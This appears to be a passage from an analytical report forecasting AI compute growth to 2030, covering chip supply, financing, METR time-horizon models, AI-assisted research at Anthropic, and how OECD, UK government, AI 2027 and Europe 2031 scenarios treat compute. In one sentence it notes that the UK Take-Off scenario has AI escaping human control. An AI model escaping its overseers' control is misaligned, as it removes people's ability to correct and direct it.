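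By one calculation, keeping up 4x growth once AI laboratories had no more chips to take from other users would require capital expenditure to more than double every year, even with better chips. Doubling alone would raise spending from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030, or around 7% of today's world output. Progress would probably not stop if spending levelled off, because constant spending would still add chips and the chips would still improve.

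Companies outside the leading group could delay the limit by buying more chips, which would raise total supply, and high prices encourage them to do so. But the laboratories' bidding also helped raise the price of an hour of chip time by about 30% in the first months of 2026, so some of their extra spending buys no extra compute.

### Money

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, is about the cost of the computing system that trains the largest model. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. Its site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026. Nesov estimated that this would increase computing power about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55x a year.

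Chip performance per dollar improves by only about 1.4x a year, so most of that growth had to come from larger budgets. The leading systems of 2024 cost $4 billion to $5 billion, and Nesov expected the Abilene system to cost $22 billion to $28 billion. If costs kept growing at this rate, 2.35x a year, a leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered the 2028 figure just about plausible and the 2030 figure out of reach unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then.

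If budgets stop rising, growth falls from 3.55x to 1.4x a year. Nesov projected that training systems would become about 2,000 times more powerful between 2022 and 2028, and that at 1.4x a year the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until about 2050. He also expected natural text to run out around 2029, which would reduce the benefit of each extra dollar spent on compute.

One commenter thought Nesov's slowdown was too severe and estimated growth from the supply of chips instead of from budgets. If each year the world produced 1.3x as much chip area and each unit of area delivered 1.2x as much compute, total compute would grow 1.56x a year. The commenter attributed the gap to Nesov's assumption that chip makers' profit margins stay fixed. When customers stop increasing their budgets, those margins should shrink, and the same budget will buy more chips.

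Nesov replied that removing the margins could cut the cost of a training system by 60% at most, which would save less than three of the 22 years. But he accepted that budgets might grow by 1.1x a year as AI spread through the economy, which would raise growth to 1.54x a year and nearly close the gap. He expected a painful contraction in the early 2030s, followed by faster growth from a lower base. Another participant objected to both estimates because rising chip sales pay for the research that makes chips better, so chips might improve more slowly if sales stopped growing.

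For scenarios that end in 2030, the timing of the slowdown matters far more than whether growth falls to 1.4x or 1.56x a year. Over two years, those rates multiply compute by 2.0 and 2.4, while 3.55x a year multiplies it by almost 13. According to a later forum comment in *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, training compute will grow fairly fast until some time between 2029 and 2031, when leading companies would have 5 GW training systems.

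Borrowing has so far allowed larger budgets. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines a plan for $50 billion of computing infrastructure that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when it was earning less than $9 billion a year. Investors committed to lend $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's chips. A company set up for the deal buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. Another $15.2 billion of debt pays for five data centres.

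Lenders agreed to this largely because stronger companies promised to cover part of any losses. Broadcom, which makes the chips with Google, backs $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charged 5.75% on most of the debt that Broadcom backs and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it does not, which ranks last for repayment. In August 2026, before the worst of the falls in technology shares, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the limit in the near term. That conclusion is compatible with financing becoming the limit after 2028.

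A five-year lease makes the first of Nesov's two figures, $140 billion, look affordable. The system would cost $28 billion a year before interest and power, and Anthropic was already spending on compute at a rate of almost $40 billion a year in late 2026. A $770 billion system would cost $154 billion a year, more than OpenAI and Anthropic were earning together in August 2026. Whether a laboratory can pay for it in 2030 depends on how much revenue grows by then.

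### The forecasts against growth in 2026

The forecast about training runs has the clearest support from growth in 2026. Training compute grew roughly 3x a year between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, close to what Edelman expected once runs stopped getting longer. But two models are weak evidence, and a low growth rate can have other causes, such as Anthropic's decision to postpone a large run.

Laboratories' total compute shows no slowdown yet. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, and committed to about $50 billion of compute spending in 2026, roughly three times the 2025 figure. Edelman and Ho's forecast started from growth of 2.2x, so the laboratories are growing faster than it assumed. The forecast could still be right, because in the reconstruction above longer lead times cause almost no delay until 2028.

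Construction has also gone faster than they expected in at least one case. In their 2025 article, they projected that Meta's Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 GW, would open in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects the site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. In posts reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI predicts a pause, with no site meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, then a return to the trend by early 2028.

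The world's supply of AI computing power has grown about as forecasters expected. *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, projected growth of 2.25x a year from roughly 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025. That implies about 18 million by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that sellers had delivered about 20 million. Growth may be speeding up in places. The computing power of the Google chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI, though one seller's quarter is weak evidence of a worldwide trend.

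The largest training run is therefore growing more slowly, even though growth in the laboratories' budgets has not slowed. The arguments about lead times, world share and money mostly concern 2028 and later, so the 2026 figures cannot settle them.

### What could postpone a slowdown

Revenue growth could postpone a slowdown the longest. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). It had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. Nesov suggested in 2025 that a product mildly useful to everyone might earn on the order of $100 billion a year, as the largest technology companies' products do. Each of the two companies was still below that level in August, but too close to it for the gap to be much evidence of a ceiling there.

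You and Bye describe two ways to interpret the jump. Coding agents may have become good enough to sell widely at the end of 2025, in which case growth should slow once most potential customers have them. ChatGPT's revenue followed that pattern, growing more than tenfold in 2023 and threefold in 2024. Alternatively, each improvement in the models may open a new market, and growth could continue as long as the improvements do. Revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again, which is a slight sign of slowing.

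Even on the optimistic reading, growth reaches a limit, because revenue that kept tripling each year would match the size of the current world economy in about six years. Either growth slows before the early 2030s, or AI will by then have changed the economy so much that today's budget limits no longer apply.

Better use of existing chips could also help, because a laboratory that can serve its customers with fewer chips can move the rest into training. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in the year to November 2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6x, according to Epoch AI. But so far demand has grown even faster.

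AI might also speed up construction or chip design. Edelman and Ho mention robots on building sites and AI systems that improve project plans, but consider both very speculative. A new chip design would still need a factory to make it. The machines for upgrading a factory come mostly from the Dutch company ASML and take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Installing them and raising production brings the total to about two years. AI would have to shorten these steps by 2028 to have much effect on the chips available in 2030.

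These remedies partly compete for the same resources. Each one delays a slowdown but brings the next limit closer. A developer that cannot train for longer uses more of its chips at once. When it has no spare chips, it rents more of the world's supply. When that supply runs short, somebody has to pay for new factories and wait for them to be built.

### Different labels for different years

The end of 5x growth in training compute already looks predetermined in Wack's sense. Training runs have already stopped getting longer, which is the main cause, and other ways of restoring the old rate would last only a year or two. A scenario that assumes 5x growth until 2030 needs an explanation of what would sustain it, much as the "three miracles" scenario did for oil.

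Fast growth in the world's compute stock is still a reasonable background assumption for 2027 and 2028, and the laboratories can still take a larger share of it. By 2029 or 2030 they will probably have little room left to increase their share, unless their growth slows earlier for other reasons. Their compute almost certainly cannot outgrow the world's indefinitely, but the year they reach that limit is uncertain. The share calculation gives a range of three to nearly eight years.

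Chip factories also limit growth, and that limit is already partly fixed. Edelman and Ho estimate that a cutting-edge factory approved in December 2026 would not produce chips until the end of 2030 or 2031. Nearly all the chips available in 2030 will therefore come from factories that already exist or are under way, including any upgrades to them ordered by about 2028.

Growth in 2029 and 2030 is a critical uncertainty because it depends on how much revenue the laboratories earn in 2027 and 2028 and how much they can borrow against it. If the largest run used 10²⁷ operations at the end of 2026 and grew 3x a year, it would reach about 8 × 10²⁸ by the end of 2030. If growth fell to 1.4x a year after 2028, it would reach about 1.8 × 10²⁸, less than a quarter as much.

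## How much the pace of compute growth changes AI progress

If compute growth slows after 2028, the largest training run of 2030 could be less than a quarter of the size it would otherwise reach. Compute growth is a critical uncertainty only if such a slowdown would make AI noticeably less capable, more expensive or available to fewer people. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated the effect on capability in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* and found that slower growth could delay some abilities by years.

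### A model linking task length to compute

The measure of progress here is time horizon, devised by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each model's success rate to the time people took. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the best models' 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months.

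METR also estimates the task length at which a model should succeed 80% of the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* calls this 80% horizon the more useful figure for deciding how much work to hand over without review. The 80% horizon is always much shorter than the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's estimates were about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%.

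Whitfill and colleagues' model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by A, the quality of the developer's algorithms:

Y = F(A × C)

Better algorithms therefore have the same effect as more compute. The second equation describes how fast algorithms improve when a laboratory spends compute E on experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ, with β and λ above zero

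Because β is positive, each further percentage gain takes more experiments than the last. If experimental compute grows steadily, algorithms improve at a steady rate of λ/β times the growth rate of E. If E stops growing, algorithms still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year.

The researchers also assumed that training and experimental compute grow together. The growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to the growth rate of research compute, which includes training and experiments but not serving users. Halving the growth rate of research compute would therefore halve the time horizon's growth rate. These rates are logarithmic, so half of 3.3x a year is about 1.8x a year.

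The researchers checked the link between compute and task length in two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each developer had trained the models in its family with much the same methods but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, the points lay close to straight lines over about four orders of magnitude, and one shared slope explained 91% of the variation within the families. This rose to 95% after adjusting for the Llama models, which Meta had trained on the same text regardless of size. The researchers did not consider the test decisive, because it covered only two families and the line flattened somewhat at the top.

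The forecast of future compute uses OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. It assumes that chip performance per dollar will keep improving at its past rate and that growth after 2030 will continue at its 2029–2030 pace. On this path, OpenAI's compute grows at close to the old rate until about 2028 and then slows.

With the slowdown in compute growth, AI would be able to complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on a simple extrapolation. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because the tasks AI can complete at that reliability are shorter to begin with, so more of the growth in task length has to happen during the slow period.

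Compute and AI time horizons have grown at nearly the same rate. If they kept doing so and compute growth fell to 1.4x a year, roughly what better chips alone provide, the horizon would double about every two years. Getting from week-long to month-long tasks would then take more than four years, compared with 14 months at the old pace.

The delays could also be longer if returns to compute diminish, as the flattening line suggested they might. Under that assumption, the researchers' estimate of the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

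### Research labour

The model's most contestable assumption is that only compute for experiments limits progress in algorithms. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that progress sustains itself on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues made the assumption partly to simplify the mathematics, and they say the model would stop applying once such a feedback loop began.

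An appendix also includes human researchers, using an estimate that labour has a weight of about two-thirds in OpenAI's research and experimental compute one-third. OpenAI's staff had grown 1.6x a year. With these figures, halving compute growth would slow the growth in task length by about 45% instead of 50%.

The change is that small only if research labour means people. If AI agents do research, labour can grow much faster than 1.6x a year. Suppose compute had been growing 3.3x a year and its growth rate halved. By the same formula, research labour would have to grow about 5.5x a year to compensate. That is fast but not absurd, since the world's capacity to run AI agents has recently grown 4.6x in a year, much faster than raw computing capacity.

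But agents also run on chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the index behind the 4.6x figure accounts for memory and communication between chips, which a count of operations leaves out. Much of the extra growth therefore came from hardware better suited to running agents. A company that stopped buying new chips would lose that source of research labour too.

### Cheaper models and better experiments

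The falling price of existing abilities is the clearest evidence of progress without larger training runs. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a finding by Cottier and colleagues that the price of using a model with a given benchmark score may be falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the score. Other researchers found that the cost of a correct answer had fallen by factors of 24.5 and 3.2 a year for two sets of mathematics problems.

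Chip performance per dollar improves by about 1.5x a year, so cheaper chips explain only a small part of these falls. Better training methods, smaller models and more efficient ways of running them probably account for most of the rest.

These figures describe how cheaply a company can reproduce what AI could already do. They are weaker evidence about the best models, because developers often train small, cheap models on the output of large, expensive ones. If the large models stopped improving, the small ones could catch up but would then lose an important source of training material.

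The best models have also improved faster since developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI reports that the leading score on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. The cause is hard to isolate because, as Epoch AI notes, several changes came within a few months of one another. Developers used more compute to produce each answer and did more reinforcement learning, which also uses compute, though neither change requires a larger pretraining run.

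Choosing better experiments could reduce the need for compute more directly. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this on eight research problems, such as selecting training data and pretraining small language models. The AI model being tested planned each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on one H100 chip. The researchers also recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

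Each model's multiplier measures how much computing time it saved relative to the expert. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a result and the model needed 20, the multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), which is worth about eleven months of compute growth at 2.5x a year. The leading multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

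If this continued, it would soon outweigh any plausible change in chip supply. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. But while recent AI models reach an expert's result much sooner, their final scores, measured without regard to computing time, have kept doubling at the same rate, every 14.6 months.

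The problems also had clear scores and quick feedback, and each fitted on one chip. Some ideas work in a small model but fail in a large one, and developers can find out which only by training a large model. Better judgment multiplies what a laboratory gets from whatever compute it has, so extra chips still help.

### What sped up Anthropic's research

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing roughly 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to help from AI, and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. The data site Globaia reports the underlying trend, in which Anthropic's models gained about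 15 points a year on its version of the Capabilities Index before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards.

METR excluded an increase in the growth rate of training compute as the cause of the speed-up, which fits Anthropic's statement in December that most of its models had used no more than 10²⁶ operations. But training compute could still have been responsible for much of the progress both before and after October 2025, and METR did not test what would have happened if it had stopped growing.

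Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4x when other laboratories' models are included.

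### Whether better algorithms need more compute

Much of the dispute since then has been about compute for experiments, which can grow quickly even when training runs do not. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that faster researchers have more ideas to test, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, labour would have to rise 3.5x to double the pace of progress. Doubling both labour and compute would also double it. On this view, AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's speed-up.

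The result would matter for Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. Progress must be twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra reads METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. If Tadepalli is right, the speedup less clearly meets the second condition.

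Compute could limit AI progress because running an experiment still takes compute, even though AI can write and debug one in hours. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, expects faster researchers to put more pressure on hardware and on the checking of results. We can't tell from history how much slower compute growth would hold back progress, because algorithms have improved rapidly only while compute was also growing rapidly.

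However, researchers can get more from each experiment by choosing better ones, as TasteVal suggests, or by testing ideas on small models first. Labs can also move chips from other work to experiments. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the following 12 months, according to Globaia, although its view changed several times during the investigation and it may have missed some bottlenecks. Twelve months is too short to show the effects of a slowdown that began in 2028 or later, because Anthropic's compute will probably still be growing quickly throughout 2027.

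The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Tadepalli's formula gives compute a weight of 0.45 in research, and the estimate in Whitfill and colleagues' appendix gives it about a third. In both, additional labour speeds up research considerably, but less than proportionally. Ten times the labour would make research about 3.5 times faster in Tadepalli's formula.

Compute would still play a large role even if experiments needed none, because larger training runs also improve models directly. If research labour kept growing 1.6x a year in that case, halving a compute growth rate of 3.3x a year would still slow the growth in task length by more than a third, according to the formula with human researchers. Only much faster growth in research labour, or in what each researcher achieves, could offset that slowdown.

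### The seven-year delay and progress in 2026

The length of tasks AI can complete has grown much faster than the trend Whitfill and colleagues started from. If that length doubled every seven months and reached a month during 2029, the 50% horizon would have been two to six hours in April 2026. Globaia reports that the horizon was roughly 17 hours by then and was doubling every 129 days, or growing about 7x a year. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it changed its task set in January 2026, so the comparison is approximate.

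If the 50% horizon doubles every 129 days, it would reach a working month of 167 hours around the middle of 2027. At the same rate, the 80% horizon, starting from 70 minutes in February 2026, would reach that length in August 2028. The projected slowdown in OpenAI's compute begins at about that time, so it would hardly delay month-long tasks. The seven-year figure is therefore out of date as a forecast for that milestone.

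The faster trend is also hard to explain with the model. If task length grew only in proportion to research compute, research compute would have had to grow about 7x a year, but OpenAI's total computing power grew around 4x a year in 2024 and 2025. Reinforcement learning may explain part of the gap, because developers increased it very rapidly from a tiny share of their compute. Help from AI may explain another part, at least in 2026.

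The delay from slower compute growth may only have moved to harder tasks, so none of this shows that compute has stopped mattering. Suppose the 80% horizon reaches a month in August 2028, compute growth then falls from 4x to 1.4x a year, and growth in task length slows in proportion. The doubling time for task length would rise from 129 days to about 18 months. Year-long tasks would arrive in late 2033 instead of late 2029, a delay of four years.

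Long software tasks with clear success criteria are also easier for AI than much ordinary work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its staff's own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. METR's *Notes* page reports a similar gap in programming, where project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in one popular benchmark. Forecasts of when AI can do a month of somebody's job should therefore give later dates than forecasts based on METR's tasks, and a slowdown around 2029 is more likely to affect those later dates.

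### Timing, cost and competition

The pace of compute growth most affects when AI gains abilities that it has not reached by about 2028. Before then, the compute paths that scenario writers are likely to consider have had little time to diverge. Globaia reports that in November 2026, all six people who wrote a forecast for the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, expected an AI system that matches the best human researchers at AI companies to arrive during 2027. If they are right, that system will arrive before any slowdown of the kind expected after 2028. The supply of chips would then mainly affect how much research many copies of the system could do.

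The publication Scheme, which Globaia also cites, points out that a one-time jump fits METR's data as well as a self-reinforcing loop does. If the jump came from one larger training run and AI's real contribution is a speed-up of 1.2x to 1.5x, it forecasts superintelligence around 2030. By then the difference between fast and slow compute growth could be large.

The effect of compute growth on cost depends largely on which models people want to use. Today's AI abilities will probably become far cheaper on any compute path, since most of the fall in price comes from sources other than better chips. A scenario about the spread of those abilities, including their misuse, therefore hardly needs more than one compute path. Compute growth matters more for access to the newest models. Epoch AI expects that a shortage of compute would raise its price for those willing to pay, while everyday users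 would move to smaller, cheaper models.

A slowdown in compute growth can also narrow or widen the gap between leading laboratories and their competitors, depending on its cause. According to Epoch AI, the best models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, and the gap has widened slightly since October 2025. Some competitors have far less hardware. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia studied by Epoch AI has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. If leading laboratories run out of money for larger systems, such competitors have time to catch up. If chips become scarce instead, companies with long-term supply contracts keep growing and the rest fall further behind.

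## How published scenario sets treat compute growth

Few scenario writers have treated compute growth as a separate uncertainty. Three of five prominent scenario sets from 2025 and 2026 compare several futures, with compute as one possible cause of faster or slower AI progress. The other two each present one detailed story with a single calculated path for compute.

The scenario sets that describe several futures are all written for policymakers. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues wrote *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. British officials are the main readers of the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). *The future of AI* presents scenarios that the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, finished in April 2025. AI 2027, also from April 2025, and Europe 2031, a 2026 account of Europe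 falling behind in AI, each describe a single future.

| Scenario set | Number of scenarios | What differs between them | Compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD (Hobbs and colleagues) | 4, with 8 variants | Pace of AI progress | One of several causes of that pace |
| Government Office for Science | 5 | Six uncertainties, including capability and adoption | Part of the capability uncertainty |
| UK health department's adaptation | 3 of those 5 | Access, security, adoption and global cooperation | No scenario in which it slows AI progress |
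| CFG | 5, with 2 endings each | Pace of progress and concentration of developers | A background assumption that varies |
| AI 2027 | 1, with 2 endings | Whether the leading developer slows down | One path, at 2.25x a year to the end of 2027 |
| Europe 2031 | 1, with an alternative epilogue | Europe's AI policy | One path, slowing to 1.25x a year by 2031 |

### The OECD's four classes

Hobbs and colleagues sort possible futures into four classes, in which AI progress stalls soon after 2025, slows, continues at its recent pace, or accelerates enough for AI to match or surpass people at most cognitive tasks by 2030. They assign no probabilities. The experts they consulted mostly expected something between "slows" and "continues", but all thought a wide range of outcomes plausible.

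Compute plays a part in every class. Progress might stall because developers cannot get more compute and data, or because investment drops sharply. It might slow because larger models bring smaller gains and investors lose interest, or because energy and infrastructure run short. In the "continues" class, compute grows on trend, with no serious limits before 2030. In the "accelerates" class, larger training runs combine with research breakthroughs and AI's help with AI research.

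But a planner who knows the class still does not know how fast compute will grow. Hobbs and colleagues note that progress could also stall for technical reasons while investment stays high, so a planner who prepares for a stall still has to ask whether the data centres will be built. That question matters more to the electricity company in Selin's example than how capable the models are.

Hobbs and colleagues rely on Epoch AI's 2024 study and judge that compute growth on trend is possible through 2030. In the same passage they call limits on power and water "critical uncertainties". The two judgments are compatible, since growth on trend can be possible without being likely.

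Hobbs and colleagues report mixed evidence on water. A group of data centres in Iowa reportedly used 6% of the district's water in one month while OpenAI was training GPT-4, and Google stopped a project in Chile after concerns about water. But Microsoft has promised that its new designs will recirculate their cooling water, with the first sites due in late 2027. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that water may not be a lasting bottleneck. They are more concerned about power, which they expect to start limiting the largest training runs around 2030. A limit that starts then would have little effect on scenarios that end in mid-2030.

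### How 2026 overtook the stall

To illustrate the classes, Hobbs and colleagues projected the length of software task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, starting from 137 minutes in 2025.

| Class | Assumption | Task length in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Stops at double the 2025 length | 4 hours |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Continues | Doubles every seven months | 24 days |
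| Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | More than a month |

These are 24-hour days, so the "continues" figure is 576 hours of work, or about three and a half months of full-time employment.

The OECD published the paper in February 2026, using evidence up to October 2025. Also in February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with a time horizon of about 12 hours, three times what the "stalls" class allows for 2030. Progress may have exceeded the "slows" class too. If the horizon was 17 hours in April and kept doubling every 129 days, it passed that class's 48-hour limit around October 2026. The evidence against "slows" is much weaker than the evidence against "stalls", because measurements of such long tasks are unreliable and other kinds of task have their own projections.

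Investment plans have also exceeded a projection that Hobbs and colleagues cited as a reason to doubt a slowdown. Goldman Sachs had projected that five US companies would invest $736 billion in 2025 and 2026 combined, but the four largest spenders planned about that much for 2026 alone.

AI progress can no longer stall at the 2025 level, but it could still stall later. Hobbs and colleagues mention a future in which AI advances rapidly through 2027 and then plateaus. Anyone using the set now should keep the stall scenario but start it from a higher level. This also changes the role of compute, because companies would have installed several more years' worth of chips before a stall in 2028.

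### Compute inside capability in the UK set

The Government Office for Science built its five scenarios from six critical uncertainties: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. It scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. Compute is one of eight items under capability, along with data and algorithmic efficiency. In the previous edition, constraints on AI development came under an uncertainty about ownership and access. The office moved them to capability because it saw a more direct link there.

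The capability scale ties scarce compute to weak AI. At the bottom of the scale, constraints slow progress, and at the top, progress accelerates. There is no separate place for a world in which chips are scarce but AI still improves quickly, or one in which chips are plentiful but AI disappoints.

Progress slows after 2028 in the two scenarios with the lowest capability score. In Slow Burn, the causes are compute constraints, the limits of current model designs, and a shortage of good data for specialised work. In Open Frontier, geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and makes compute scarce.

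The two slowdowns have different effects, so the cause of a compute shortage can matter as much as its size. In Slow Burn, law, public opposition and unreliable systems hold back adoption, not compute. In Open Frontier, the shortage pushes businesses towards cheaper open-weight models. Anyone can download and modify these, including criminals and hostile states, and attacks generally outpace defences.

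Compute also differs between two scenarios with the same capability score. In Augmented Growth, demand for AI outstrips the electricity grid and the supply of data centres. Organisations have to choose where to use AI, which helps keep people involved in most tasks and gives the labour market time to adjust. In Transformation Economy, some compute limits remain but are less restrictive. More energy, more compute and better algorithms make AI much cheaper to run, and companies replace large numbers of office workers from 2029.

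The compute shortage in Augmented Growth mainly affects running models, while most debate about compute growth is about training them. The office varied compute while holding capability constant, so it came close to treating compute as a separate uncertainty, even though its framework lists compute under capability.

An annex lists the conditions assumed in the scenarios with higher adoption and job displacement. Investment in computing accelerates worldwide, and the total computing power of the world's AI chips keeps growing exponentially. The office calls these conditions "highly uncertain" and recommends further modelling. It also cites Edelman and Ho's argument that longer lead times could slow growth.

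But the annex gives no growth rate. Growth of 1.25x a year and growth of 2.5x a year are both exponential, yet after four years the faster rate gives 16 times as much computing power as the slower one, enough for far more automation.

### How the health department fixed an uncertainty

The UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted these scenarios to test its own plans, and the Government Office for Science published the exercise as a model for other departments. The health department kept the framework but made high AI capability a baseline assumption. It reasoned that advanced AI would exist regardless, and that the open question for health and care was how the UK would deploy and govern it and capture its value.

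The department then gave four of the remaining uncertainties a meaning suited to health care:

- Access became the infrastructure and skills needed to deploy AI at scale, and the dependencies that come with them.
- Security became a question about governance, and whether it could manage risk without making the UK less competitive.
- Adoption covered how deeply AI enters the system, and whether this builds domestic capability or ties the system to one supplier's platform.
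- Global cooperation became a choice between building AI in the UK and buying it, along with the UK's influence over international standards.

The department kept three of the five original scenarios: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. All three assume advanced AI, and in Take-Off it outperforms experts at nearly everything and escapes human control. The department extended each scenario further into the future to create harsher tests.

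The department asked the same questions about each scenario. Some were strategic questions about the UK's readiness, its share of the value and its competitive position. Others were about the effects on the health system, the care system, patients, staff and equity. The department also asked clinicians, regulators, academics, officials and people from the AI sector in interviews whether the scenarios were credible and complete. Its analysts sorted the anonymised transcripts by theme and used them to refine the scenarios, while keeping the original logic.

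The department turned a critical uncertainty into a predetermined element by choosing these three scenarios. It left out Slow Burn and Open Frontier, the only two in which compute shortages slow AI progress after 2028. Compute is part of capability in the original set, so assuming advanced AI largely settled how much compute would be available. The department explained why it assumed advanced AI, but not why it assumed the supply of chips would support it.

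The assumption is reasonable for some of the department's questions. Very capable AI is probably the harder case for regulators, and a health service can become dependent on a supplier whether progress is fast or slow. The department also left open the question of access to computing power, since British hospitals could be short of it even if the world has plenty.

However, planners cannot use the three scenarios to test what happens if AI arrives late or disappoints. A plan that relies on AI to make up for missing staff would face its hardest test in Slow Burn, where public opposition deters some uses of AI in health care. In the same scenario, a market correction in 2028 destroys many start-ups, so a hospital could lose its software supplier. The Government Office for Science instructs users to test a policy against all five scenarios.

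### AI 2027's calculated path

Romeo Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027 is a detailed example of a fixed path. Dean projected that chips of a given size would become 1.35x as powerful each year and that factories would produce 1.65x as much chip area. Multiplying these rates gives growth of about 2.25x a year, which would bring the world stock to the equivalent of 100 million H100s by December 2027.

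The 1.65x figure depends on advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Dean expected factories to double their capacity for each every year, but divided that growth by about 1.2 because the newer products are harder to make. The leading AI company's compute would grow faster than the world's, at 3.4x a year, because its share of the total would also rise.

Dean labelled his estimates by how much they depended on the story. He considered the figures for chip production and for each company's share relatively independent of it. His estimates of how the leading company uses its chips, what it spends and what it earns depend much more on AI progressing as fast as the story says.

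The story's events hardly affect chip production. By late 2027 the leading company has superhuman AI researchers, but the average new chip is only 2.4 times as efficient as an H100, compared with 2.2 times on the old trend. This cautious assumption is consistent with the roughly two years it takes to upgrade a chip factory.

The forecast has held up well on spending as well as chips. Dean projected that the world would spend $600 billion on AI data centres in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. The largest technology companies' capital expenditure is close to both figures, though some of it goes to other things.

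A single path was easier to defend because the forecast covered less than three years. Dean expected a wafer shortage to slow growth in chip production after 2027, from 1.65x to about 1.25x a year. If chips kept improving at 1.35x a year, the computing power of each year's output would then grow by about 1.7x. A writer who extends AI 2027's 2.25x to 2030 therefore goes past the point where Dean expected growth to slow.

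### Europe 2031's slower path

Europe 2031 starts from the AI 2027 team's projections, in which world AI compute reaches 435 GW by 2030. It lowers this to about 370 GW by 2031, still more than ten times the 30 GW at the start of 2026. In its account, annual growth has already fallen from a historical 3.4x to around 2.2x and will fall to 1.25x by 2031. The current rate is close to Epoch AI's estimates.

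They expect growth to slow mainly because of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Using an estimate by Dylan Patel, they assume that about 700 of these machines will exist by 2031. If the machines made only AI chips, the chips produced from 2026 onwards could use 780 to 870 GW. But phones and computers need some of that capacity, and memory and packaging also limit production. If half the capacity went to AI chips, they could use 390 to 430 GW.

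This calculation shows that 370 GW is achievable, but not that growth must fall as low as 1.25x, since the machines could support somewhat more even at half capacity. The lower rate rests on a judgment about all the bottlenecks together, and the makers say it agrees with forthcoming work by the AI 2027 group.

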